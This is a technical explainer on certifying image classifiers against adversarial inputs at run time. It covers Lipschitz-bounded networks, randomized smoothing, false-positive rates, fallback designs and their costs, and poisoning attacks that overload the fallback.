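Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. They ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and examined the counterexamples it returned. They used a panel of other classifiers instead of a human expert, with nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label counted as reasonable if about 30% of the panel chose it, so one image could have several reasonable labels. They called a counterexample a false positive if the tested network's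 answer on it was one of those labels.

By this measure, 6.9% of the counterexamples on MNIST (48 of 695) and 1.95% on CIFAR-10 (12 of 615) were false positives. According to their tables, each figure comes from a single network at ε = 0.03. Pooling all the networks and budgets in those tables gives about 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

The researchers then inspected the counterexamples from those two networks by eye. On MNIST, they disagreed with 13 of the panel's 48 false-positive labels, but found 44 more false positives among the 647 counterexamples that the panel had considered genuine errors. That makes 79 false positives among 695 counterexamples, or 11.4%, although the paper reports 12.86%. On CIFAR-10, the same correction gives 35 of 615, or 5.7%. The rate is probably higher on MNIST because many handwritten digits resemble two numbers, while a photograph of a frog seldom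 looks like a lorry.

They also changed what the verifier checks. The panel first lists the reasonable labels for the input, and the network passes if its answer stays within that list over the whole region. For the same MNIST network at ε = 0.03, the share of false positives among the counterexamples fell to 3.2%. The number of images that passed rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993, because the verifier could usually find another counterexample with an unreasonable label.

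When a network is graded offline, these false positives are a flaw in the test because they lower the network's score for behaviour that an expert would accept. It is less clear whether they are errors at run time. If the classifier answered correctly and nobody tampered with the image, the flag is a false alarm by definition. But if a barely visible change would turn the image into a plausible 6, a second opinion could still be worthwhile, depending on how burdensome the fallback is.

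The case for flagging is stronger if someone may be attacking the system. Suppose the network classifies an image as a 0, and the verifier finds a neighbour within ε that looks like a 6 and is classified as a 6. An attacker could have started from that neighbour and changed the answer to 0 with a permitted change. A neighbour that looks like a 1 but is classified as a 3 is a much less likely starting point, because the network would already have been wrong. The counterexamples that Afzal and colleagues call false positives are therefore the ones that best fit a successful attack, and a check that ignored them would lose part of its guarantee.

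If the system releases a single answer, passing the relaxed check does not rule out a successful attack. When the reasonable labels are 0 and 6, a pass proves only that the network answers 0 or 6 throughout the region, so an attacker could still have turned a 6 into a 0. The system could avoid this problem by releasing both labels, but only where the user can act on "0 or 6". An attacker could also target the panel of neural networks that judges the received image, since an adversarial example that adds a wrong label to the list of reasonable labels would make the check easier to pass.

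## Classifiers designed to make the check cheap

The experiments above used verifiers on networks that were not designed for verification. An engineer can instead design a classifier with a limit, known in advance, on how fast its scores can change as the input changes. The check then needs little more than the scores the network already computes. Mangal and colleagues contend that certification is useful mainly for networks trained this way, because checks fast enough for run time are too loose on other networks.

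### A limit on how fast scores can change

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. For a run-time check, the relevant function is the margin of the predicted class c over a rival t. Call K the constant for that pair of classes. Then for any two inputs x and x′, the margins differ by at most K · ‖x − x′‖. Within ε of x, the margin can therefore fall by at most εK:

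f(x′)_c − f(x′)_t ≥ f(x)_c − f(x)_t − εK.

If the margin at x exceeds εK, it stays positive everywhere within ε of x, so t cannot score higher than c there. If this holds for every rival class, each with its own constant, the classification does not change within ε. The smallest ratio of margin to constant is a certified radius.

Suppose the top two scores are 4.0 and 2.5 and the constant for the pair is 3. The margin is 1.5 and the certified radius is 1.5/3 = 0.5. At ε = 0.4 the margin can fall by at most 1.2, so the input passes. A class with a lower score can reduce the certified radius if its pair constant is large enough. If a third class scores 1.0 and has a pair constant of 8, its margin of 3.0 gives a radius of 3.0/8 = 0.375, which becomes the certified radius for the whole answer.

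For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4), K is 5 and the calculation gives the exact radius. A deep network is steeper in some places than in others, and K must be at least as large as its steepest slope, so the true radius around most inputs is larger than the certified one. The check is sound but incomplete, and it never produces a counterexample.

### Where the constant comes from

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is enough, because a value that is too large only shrinks the certified radius. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' constants. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the network can stretch it by a factor of at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In ℓ2, the constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch any vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1.

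On ordinary networks this product is so large that the certified radii are useless. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the past decade's work, compares two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin vanished within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, so a large margin means little unless one also knows how quickly it can shrink. A network with a controlled Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of about 0.24.

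Most designers give every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network's constant is also at most 1. The vector of scores then moves no further than the input does. For a given movement, the margin between two scores shrinks most when the higher score falls and the lower one rises by the same amount, so the constant for each pair of scores is at most √2 in ℓ2.

The layers should also avoid shrinking distances, because that shrinks the network's margins. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, meet both requirements. Some methods penalise non-orthogonal weights during training, while others compute the weights with a formula that always yields an orthogonal matrix. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead adjust the training steps so that the weights stay orthogonal throughout. They also prove that a filter sliding over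 a single-channel image preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign. Their network therefore uses shifts to mix information from neighbouring pixels.

These requirements rule out some popular components. Standard attention, the central mechanism of transformer networks, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

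### An extra class for "no answer"

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the check into the classifier as an additional class, ⊥, which means that the network abstains. Its score is

f(x)_⊥ = the largest value of f(x)_t + εK over all rivals t,

with the K that belongs to each pair. This is the strongest rival's score after adding the most that it could gain on c within ε. If c still has the highest score, the argument above certifies the answer. Otherwise ⊥ wins. In the two-class example, ⊥ scores 2.5 + 1.2 = 3.7 at ε = 0.4, so the network answers. At ε = 0.6, ⊥ scores 2.5 + 1.8 = 4.3, which beats 4.0, and the network abstains.

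The simpler version of the method gives each class its own constant and adds the two. The pair constant is often smaller than this sum because two scores that share most of their computation tend to rise and fall together.

The name "globally robust" describes a property of the whole classifier. If the check runs at ε/2, any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same class unless at least one of them receives ⊥. The proof uses the same halfway argument as before.

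The usual training loss already discourages ⊥. The correct label of a training image is always one of the ordinary classes, so the loss penalises the network whenever ⊥ scores highly, even if the correct class outscores every other ordinary class. Training can reduce this penalty by widening the network's margins or lowering its constants. Leino and colleagues got better results from a loss with two parts, one for accuracy and one for the difference that adding ⊥ makes to the output.

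This training reduced the bound on the constant by several orders of magnitude compared with an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 the computed bound was 15.8, and a search for steep places in the network showed that the true constant was at least 11.0. If Leino and colleagues could have used 11.0, verified robust accuracy would have risen from 58% to 64%, so the loose bound caused part of the lost accuracy.

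Constants measured near each input need not certify more inputs than a single constant that covers the whole input space. Leino and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of inputs that local constants can certify, some other network gives the same answers and can be certified on all of them with a single global constant. The theorem does not provide a method for training that network.

A global constant makes the check almost free, because engineers compute it once after training and store it. Each new input then needs one addition per rival class and a comparison. Leino and colleagues timed several methods on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using the same network design:

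| Method | Time for 10,000 images |
| --- | --- |
| Globally robust network | 0.4 seconds |
| Lipschitz bounds computed around each input | 5.8 seconds |
| Extension of Wong and Kolter's method | 42 minutes |
| Randomized smoothing | 10.2 hours |

The fastest time works out to 0.04 milliseconds per image, but the graphics card processed images in large batches, and a single image would take longer. The method works best in ℓ2 because the layer-by-layer bound is loose in ℓ∞. A certificate is invalid if the stored constant is too small, so Tobler and colleagues wrote a formally verified version of the check.

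The same idea works when a network gives many answers at once. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies it to networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, person, car and so on. Each pixel's label has its own certified radius r, but the attacker has a single budget ε for the whole image. To change a group of labels, the attacker needs ε to be at least the square root of the sum of their r². To bound how many labels can change, the check sorts the pixels from smallest radius to largest and adds up r² until the total passes ε². If every pixel had a radius of 0.1, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could change at most 0.25/0.01 = 25 labels. The certificate took less than a tenth of a second to compute on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

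### Certifying a set of classes

*Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) lets a network certify a small set of top classes instead of a single one. A satellite photograph may show a highway crossing a pasture, for example, and a network that has to choose between "highway" and "pasture" will often be close to choosing either. Abstaining would be unnecessary if the user only needs to know that the picture shows one of the two.

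The top k classes pass the check if each of them leads every class outside the top k by more than ε times the constant for that pair. Suppose the scores are 4.0, 3.8 and 1.0, all pair constants are 3, and ε is 0.5, so a rival can gain at most 1.5. The top class alone fails because it leads the second by only 0.2. The top two pass because the weaker of them leads the third by 2.8. The system can then release both labels with a proof that they remain the top two throughout the region.

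The network may use any k up to a chosen maximum. Fixing k at 2 would cause some inputs that pass with k = 1 to fail. For example, with scores of 4.0, 2.0 and 1.9, the top class passes on its own, but the top two fail because the second and third classes might swap places.

Afzal and colleagues' relaxed check used a panel of other networks to list the reasonable labels. Leino and Fredrikson's method takes the list from the classifier's own certified scores, so an attacker has no panel to fool. But the classifier may group classes that no person would confuse, so they let engineers specify which classes may appear together. They report that the relaxed networks rejected fewer inputs and had higher certified accuracy on satellite images and on two photograph collections with 100 and 200 classes. This certified accuracy measures performance on an easier task, so it isn't comparable with verified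 robust accuracy for a single label.

### Randomized smoothing: a vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing doesn't require a known constant for the network. The system makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, classifies the copies with an ordinary network, and returns the most common class. This whole procedure is called the "smoothed" classifier, and the certificate applies to its answers, not to those of the network inside it.

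Let pA be the probability that the classifier assigns a noisy copy to the leading class A, and pB the probability that it assigns one to the runner-up. The derivation uses Φ(z), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and its inverse Φ⁻¹. For example, about 90% of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

If the inner network classifies everything on one side of a flat boundary as A, and the input lies on that side at distance d from the boundary, a noisy copy of the input stays on that side with probability Φ(d/σ). Therefore Φ⁻¹(pA) = d/σ, and moving the input by δ straight towards the boundary lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by δ/σ. A flat boundary is the worst case. For any inner network, Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance.

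Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB) can therefore serve as scores with a known Lipschitz constant. One may fall while the other rises, so the constant for the pair is at most 2/σ. Dividing the margin by this constant, as before, gives

radius = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Brau and colleagues point out that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the same radius in 2019. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

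More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, so the network inside usually has to train on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results for smoothing with uniform noise in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 10.2% with ordinary training and 69.8% with training on noisy images.

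Nobody knows pA exactly, so the system uses the votes to compute a lower bound on it. This bound has only a small probability of being wrong, often 0.1%, and the system can use one minus the bound as an upper limit on pB. If the lower bound is one half or less, the system abstains because it can't be confident that A would win. A run-time check also withholds the answer if the certified radius is smaller than ε.

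The number of copies limits the radius even if every copy receives the same class. For σ = 0.5 and an error probability of 0.1%, the limits are:

| Copies, all classified alike | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Leino and colleagues note that certification can require up to 100,000 noisy copies of each input, which is why it took ten hours in their timing test. Massena and colleagues cite a smoothing method that took 1,204 seconds per image on a task that labels every pixel. The Laplace-bridged method makes certification nearly ten times faster by calculating how the noise passes through a locally linear version of the network.

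The guarantee is statistical. At an error probability of 0.1%, a system that processes a million inputs may issue up to about a thousand certificates based on an overestimate of pA. Many would still be true, but nothing identifies the false ones. If the system draws fresh noise each time, an attacker who can resubmit an input gets another chance of an error with each attempt.

### How often these checks flag real inputs

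Most work on these classifiers reports test-set percentages. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, instead used the checks to accept or reject individual images. One of their classifiers was SortNet, a CIFAR-10 network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. As the theory requires, the check flagged every successful attack within the budget. The cost was the share of untampered images that it also flagged:

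| ε (ℓ2) | Untampered images flagged | Flagged using SortNet's own certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 59.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 86.0% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 100.0% |

By Zhang and colleagues' own definitions, both rules flag an image when its margin divided by √2 is below ε. The lower rates they present as an advantage of their method therefore probably come from the constant used to compute SortNet's radius, not from a new principle. In either column, a check at ε = 0.5 would withhold classifications for most ordinary inputs.

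They also tested smoothing with 512 noisy copies and σ = 0.25 on an ordinary ImageNet network. At ε = 0.1, it flagged 17% of untampered images but only 34% of successful attacks. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only the majority vote among the noisy copies, and the attacks had changed the ordinary network's answer. A system that uses smoothing as a check therefore has to output the majority vote. At ε = 1.0, the check flagged every image. If the allowed error was the usual 0.1%, no image could have passed, because even 512 unanimous copies certify a radius of only about 0.55 at that noise level.

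For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues replaced the unknown constant with an estimate of the steepness near each input. On a CIFAR-10 network, the resulting detectors flagged all the attacks tested, and the paper describes 62% to 82% of those attacks as formally certified. But determining whether an attack counts as certified requires the untampered original, which a deployed system does not have. At run time, these detectors therefore give the same kind of empirical evidence as CLEVER.

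The network's training mattered far more than the choice of detector. At ε = 0.5, one of these detectors flagged 93.6% of untampered images on the ordinary network but 32.2% on a network of the same design trained on attacked images.

### Current verified robust accuracy

The best recent figures come from LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues scaled to 512 million parameters (adjustable weights) for CIFAR-10 and two billion for ImageNet. The table compares it with the 2021 globally robust network and BRONet, a strong design from 2025. All budgets are measured in the ℓ2 norm, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

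| Data and network | ε | Accuracy | Verified robust accuracy | Correct answers withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, globally robust (2021) | 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 40% |
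| ImageNet, BRONet | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 22% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 28% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 45% |

The CIFAR-10 figures for BRONet and LipNeXt come from training with extra images generated by another network. LipNeXt scores higher, but a run-time check would withhold a slightly larger share of its correct answers than of BRONet's, because the additional answers LipNeXt gets right are often too close to the decision boundary to certify.

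Ordinary networks are more accurate than certifiable ones, though the difference on CIFAR-10 has become small. Yan and Weng's ordinarily trained network reached about 97.5%, less than five points above LipNeXt. On ImageNet, ordinary classifiers have exceeded 80% for years, so certifiable networks are still more than 20 points less accurate, even before the check withholds any classifications.

These budgets are also small. An ℓ2 change of 36/255, or about 0.14, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each colour value by about two thirds of a step on the 255-step brightness scale. The common ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 size twelve times that of the 36/255 change. The panda attack, at 0.007 per value on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, has an ℓ2 size of about 2.7, which exceeds even the ImageNet budget of 1.

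An engineer has to choose ε before training. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for each of the two budgets, and the one for ε = 1 was 16 points less accurate on unaltered photographs. An engineer can raise ε on a finished network, but the share of withheld answers then rises quickly, as the CIFAR-10 rows show.

### Is the lost accuracy inevitable?

Several theoretical papers argue that robustness and accuracy conflict. The best-known, by Tsipras and colleagues in 2019, proves a trade-off in a simple model where each class's inputs follow a bell curve. Mangal and colleagues, several of whom develop Lipschitz networks, object that the classes in this model overlap. Two natural inputs can then be almost identical but have different correct labels, so no classifier could be both accurate and robust on them.

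If different classes are always at least 2ε apart, a classifier can place its boundary halfway between them without losing accuracy. Mangal and colleagues cite a stronger result that Leino proved in 2023. On such data, there is a function whose margin, divided by its Lipschitz constant, equals the exact robustness radius everywhere. For that function, computing this ratio would be as good as running a complete verifier.

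This answers the claim that a conflict must exist in principle, at least where the classes are separate. It doesn't show that anyone can train the ideal function, and Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that approximating it takes a larger network than robustness alone would require. The theory is also incomplete for most classifiers, because they have several outputs. Brau and colleagues report that some networks with a constant of 1 are known to approximate every function with that constant if the output is a single number, but that the question remains open for several outputs.

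Experiments support the view that limited size and data account for much of the loss in accuracy. On 400 ImageNet classes at ε = 1, making LipNeXt's layers four times as wide raised accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and verified robust accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, larger networks were more accurate but less robust until Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training data. Adding those images raised a 256-million-parameter network's verified robust accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2%, and also raised its ordinary accuracy.

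The returns diminish, however. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training data added about 5% to verified robust accuracy. They also report that the record for robustness against tested attacks, 74%, took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The researchers who set it estimated that reaching a plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many. That much computation would be a practical barrier even if no theorem rules out the result.

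The argument for separation also has a limit, which Leino and Fredrikson's satellite photographs illustrate. When an image shows two classes, the correct label is partly arbitrary, and nearly identical images may have different labels. Some loss is then unavoidable if a system must certify a single label, but certifying a set of labels can avoid it.

### From test scores to live traffic

Verified robust accuracy doesn't count answers that are wrong but certified, and a run-time check would release them. LipNeXt misclassified 7.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The share of released answers that are wrong could therefore be anywhere from 0%, if none of those errors passed the check at 36/255, to 8.2%, if all of them did. For ImageNet at 36/255, the range is 0% to 51%. The true figures are probably well inside these ranges, but an engineer would have to measure them separately.

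Test sets also contain only images that belong to one of the classes. A camera in use will sometimes send a picture of something else, and any label the classifier gives it will be wrong. A Lipschitz check can certify that label as easily as a correct one, because the check depends only on the margin and the Lipschitz constant.

Attackers can also lower the pass rate by altering inputs so that the check flags them, but for a Lipschitz check the test scores put a limit on the drop. As with interval bounds, an input certified at 2ε still passes at ε after any change of up to ε, because such a change lowers each margin by at most εK. LipNeXt's score of 68.6% at 72/255 is therefore a minimum for how often it would give a certified, correct answer at ε = 36/255 when an attacker can change each input by up to 36/255, on inputs like those in the test set. Without an attack, the figure would be 81.7%.

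## What a system does with a flagged input

Even at a small budget, a run-time check on LipNeXt would withhold about one in eight of its correct answers on CIFAR-10 photographs, and something else would then have to handle those photographs. Lorenz and colleagues observed that research on verifiers had rarely addressed this stage. They divide the possible fallbacks by what the system gives up. Some always produce an answer, but a less reliable one, while others maintain answer quality but make some answers late, expensive or unavailable.

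### Choosing a fallback

If a decision can't wait, the system can pass the flagged input to a simpler model. Lorenz and colleagues suggest a second network that is less accurate but more robust, or a set of hand-written rules. The simplest fallback returns the same answer for every input, so no attacker can influence it. This makes sense where one kind of mistake is much less serious than the other, for example where a machine can treat anything doubtful as an obstacle.

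The certificate does not cover the fallback's answers. A sound check flags every attack within ε that changes the classifier's answer, so attacks make up a much larger share of the inputs that reach the fallback than of those that reach the classifier. A second network without its own check may be a poor fallback, because an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

When a wrong answer is worse than none, the system can withhold its answer. An authentication system that cannot reliably identify someone refuses access. A moving machine has to do something even without an answer, and Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that stops when its obstacle detection fails. This works only if stopping is safe, which it may be for a car on a quiet street but not for an aircraft in flight.

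Releasing the answer with a warning suits users who can judge it for themselves, such as a radiologist who can see the scan. The warning does not protect anyone who acts on answers automatically. Cullen and colleagues recommend that only people with trusted access to the model see its certificates, because attackers can use them to search for adversarial examples. A warning to the public should therefore leave out the certified radius.

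People are a good fallback for images because they usually can't see the change that fooled the network. A reviewer who receives an altered image of a 4 still reads it as a 4, even without knowing that anyone tampered with it.

Before asking a person, the system can call a slower and more exact verifier. Suppose this verifier costs v per input, a person costs p, and the verifier clears a share s of the flags. Each flag costs p without the verifier and v + (1 − s)p with it, so the extra step pays if

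v < s·p.

s varies greatly between networks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, branch and bound would have cleared at least two thirds of the flags that linear bounds raised on a small MNIST network, but only about 1% of those on a residual CIFAR-10 network. If a person needs five seconds per image, the exact verifier would have to take less than about 3.4 seconds per image to save time on the first network, and less than about 0.05 seconds on the second. A slower verifier can still save money, since computing time is cheaper than a person's time. The exact verifier will also release some wrong answers that the weaker one had withheld by luck.

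*Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) describes a design for checking learned updates inside a deployed network. In this design, a failed check first triggers a calculation with tighter bounds, and the system falls back completely only if the failure persists.

If reviewers have limited hours, the system can sort inputs by certified radius and show reviewers those with the smallest radii first. Cullen and colleagues accept that radii could be used to rank risks, but stress that no theory supports the ranking. An attack that pushes an input far past the decision boundary may give it a large radius, which would put it near the bottom of the list. Radii also have no fixed meaning across datasets. A distance of 2 from an image might include every other image in one dataset and none in another. A ranking therefore makes most sense among inputs to the same network.

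### Traffic signs and malware

Lorenz and colleagues first consider a self-driving car that uses a neural network to read traffic signs. The car needs an answer quickly and a wrong one can be dangerous, but a person is already on board, so they consider it natural for the car to ask the driver to take over.

Their measurements suggest that this would happen too often. They trained classifiers on a German dataset with 43 kinds of traffic sign. The table shows how many unaltered signs a run-time check would flag at two ℓ∞ budgets.

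| Training | Accuracy | Flagged at 0.005 | Flagged at 0.010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 53.3% | 81.3% |
| On attacked images | 93.6% | 37.5% | 59.9% |
| For certification | 90.0% | 16.8% | 26.6% |

Even with the best of these networks and the smaller budget, the driver would have to take over at about one sign in six. On a larger network with six convolutional layers, the verifier certified nothing at 0.010, so the driver would have to read every sign. A practical design would need to try less disruptive steps first, such as checking later camera frames of the same sign or looking up the speed limit on a stored map.

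The second example is an app store that scans every new app and update for malware. The store can usually wait hours for an answer, and an unpublished app can't infect anyone. It can therefore withhold the app and send it for manual review, with time to run a slower verifier first. Publishing the app with a warning would be a poor choice, because few customers can judge whether software is malicious.

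Malware raises another difficulty because a certificate needs a definition of a small change, and the norms used for images do not suit changes such as adding a few lines of code. Cullen and colleagues mention certificates based on edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another.

### What the flags contain

Liu and colleagues' MNIST rates for distance to the boundary show which inputs might reach a fallback. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, 10 of them attacks, and the system flags every input with a certified radius below 0.010. The network misclassifies 1.38% of the 9,990 untampered inputs. The check flags 3% of the correct answers, 75% of the natural errors and nearly all of the attacks.

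| | Received | Flagged | Released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 9,852 | 296 | 9,556 |
| Natural errors | 138 | 103 | 35 |
| Attacks | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 409 | 9,591 |

The error rate among released answers to untampered inputs falls from about 1.4% to about 0.4%, but only 10 of the 409 flags, or 2.4%, come from attacks, because untampered inputs are so much more common. That share rises with the number of attacks:

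| Attacks per 10,000 inputs | Total flags | Share of flags that come from attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 409 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 495 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1,359 | 74% |

If every flag led to a security investigation, the team would carry out about 40 for each attack it found. But if a flag only prompts someone to reread the digit, its cause doesn't matter. Of the 409 flagged answers, 113 are wrong, whereas a reviewer who picked 409 inputs at random would find about six wrong answers. The check may therefore be worth having even if nobody ever attacks the system.

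A system can also count its flags to detect a wave of attacks that no single flag would reveal. Untampered traffic produces about 399 flags per 10,000 inputs, and that count typically varies by about 20 by chance. If ordinary traffic is steady, a hundred attacks would raise the count noticeably, but ten would be too few to distinguish from chance.

An operator can adjust the threshold to the number of flags the fallback can handle. With the same 10,000 inputs, Liu and colleagues' rates give these results:

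| Threshold | Inputs flagged | Natural errors released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.006 | about 76 | 70 |
| 0.010 | 409 | 35 |
| 0.014 | 1,425 | 4 |
| 0.016 | 2,512 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.006 to 0.010 adds about nine reviews for each additional natural error caught. The next increase adds more than 30 reviews per error, and the last adds about 260. An operator whose reviewers are expensive might therefore stop at 0.010, although the check also misses some attacks at the lower thresholds. These figures are rough because each rate comes from 100 inputs. For example, at 0.006 the check flagged no correct answers in the sample, but the true rate could be as high as 3%, which would add about 300 flags.

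### How useful is the whole system?

Lorenz and colleagues calculate the average usefulness of a system with a fallback as

u_total = (1 − a)·u_model + a·u_fallback,

where a is the share of inputs flagged, and u_model and u_fallback are the average usefulness of the two components. If usefulness means accuracy, and the classifier scores 98% and the fallback 90%, the system scores 97.7% when the check flags 4% of inputs, 94% when it flags half, and 90% when it flags everything. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that usefulness falls steadily as the share of flagged inputs rises, because the classifier is normally much better than the fallback.

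That conclusion assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on flagged and released inputs, whereas a good check picks out the inputs on which it does badly. In the MNIST example, the classifier is right on 99.6% of the released inputs but on only 72% of the flagged ones. So u_model should be the accuracy on released inputs, and u_fallback the accuracy on flagged ones. With a fallback that answers 90% of the flagged inputs correctly, the system's accuracy is

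0.959 × 0.996 + 0.041 × 0.90 ≈ 0.992.

The classifier alone scores 98.5% on the same traffic. The system matches that score when the fallback gets 72% of the flagged inputs right, so a fallback can improve the system even if it is less accurate than the classifier is on average. An engineer has to measure the fallback's accuracy on flagged inputs, since a badly written digit may be hard for the fallback too.

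The steady decline that Lorenz and colleagues describe does occur if an attacker causes the flags. The attacker can choose inputs that the classifier would have classified correctly, so each flag replaces a correct answer with the fallback's weaker one.

### What the fallback costs

The average cost per input follows a similar formula:

c_total = c_model + a·c_fallback.

The term c_model covers both the classifier and the verifier, and it isn't multiplied by (1 − a) because both run on every input, including those that later go to the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a network takes a few milliseconds to classify an input and a person takes at least a few seconds, roughly a thousand times as long.

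Suppose the network and verifier together take 5 milliseconds and a person takes 5 seconds. The table gives the average time per input and the number of people needed to keep up with 10,000 inputs an hour. The second row uses the share of traffic signs flagged at a budget of 0.010 when the network has been trained for certification.

| Share flagged | Average time per input | People needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
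| 4.1% | 0.21 seconds | 1 |
| 26.6% | 1.34 seconds | 4 |
| 100% | 5.01 seconds | 14 |

Even in the first row, the person accounts for almost 98% of the total time. Making the network and verifier twice as fast would save 2.5 milliseconds per input, while halving the number of flags would save about 100. A verifier that flags fewer inputs can therefore save time overall, even if it is much slower than the simplest one. Interval bounds take very little time by comparison. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports times of about 0.02 milliseconds per image on several networks with a graphics processor.

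### Attacks that overload the fallback

Abstaining creates a new weakness, because an attacker who can trigger flags can overload the fallback without causing a wrong answer. In the traffic-sign example, an attacker can alter signs so that the check fails, forcing every passing car to hand control to its driver. In the app store, an attacker can hide the trigger in a widely used software library, so that honest updates join malicious ones in the queue for manual review.

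A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose the store receives 10,000 submissions a day, normally flags 4% of them, and has enough reviewers to handle 416 cases a day. If a tenth of all submissions contain the altered library and fail the check, flags rise from 400 to 1,360 a day. The backlog then grows by 944 cases a day, and after a week about 6,600 apps and updates are waiting, some of which may fix security problems.

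Lorenz and colleagues showed that someone who tampers with a network's training can prepare such an attack in advance. In their detailed results, tampering with 1% of the training data reduced the certified share of affected MNIST images from 88.3% to 3.5%, a drop of about 85 percentage points. An attacker who controlled the whole training process reduced certified robustness on affected inputs by up to 95 points, a figure their summary attributes to tampering with 1% of the data. The difference hardly matters for the fallback, which receives nearly all the affected inputs in both cases.

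An ordinary evaluation would probably miss the tampering, because accuracy on unaffected MNIST images stayed about the same and the certified share fell by at most six percentage points. Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against tampered networks. Two detected nothing, and the third raised the certified share of affected images from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for unaffected ones.

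In one exception, the attack caused few flags. When they trained networks for certification at the largest budget, 0.05, the verifier still certified 93.6% of the affected images after the data tampering. This is worrying because accuracy on affected images, averaged over the networks for all five budgets, was only 8.8%, slightly worse than guessing among ten digits. A run-time check would probably have released mostly wrong answers, each with a valid certificate.

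Lorenz and colleagues advise operators to build a fallback that can handle the system's full load, even if tests on ordinary data suggest that the fallback will receive only occasional difficult cases. In the cost example, this means having 14 people available instead of one. They add that a guaranteed limit on how often an attacker can make the system abstain would help considerably.

The 2ε result provides such a limit if attackers can change inputs by at most ε. For LipNeXt at the smallest budget, at most about 31% of inputs like those in the test set would reach the fallback. But attackers who only want to cause flags have little reason to keep their changes small, since the altered image doesn't have to look like the original. Tampering during training also removes the limit, because the network may lose its certificates on affected inputs. The advice to plan for the full load is therefore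 sound wherever outsiders can submit inputs freely or supply some of the training data.

Few operators will keep 14 people on standby for an attack that may never come. They can instead decide beforehand what the system will do when the fallback is full, such as refuse new inputs or stop safely. The system should not release flagged answers just to clear the queue, because attackers could then disable the check by overloading the fallback.

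### Official guidance

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, and European guidance from 2025 and 2026 cover human oversight and fallbacks, but the documents described here do not require a robustness proof for each input. The Act places most of its obligations on high-risk systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard or override its output and stop it in a safe state. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers. Automation bias matters for warnings because users may treat an answer without one as correct.

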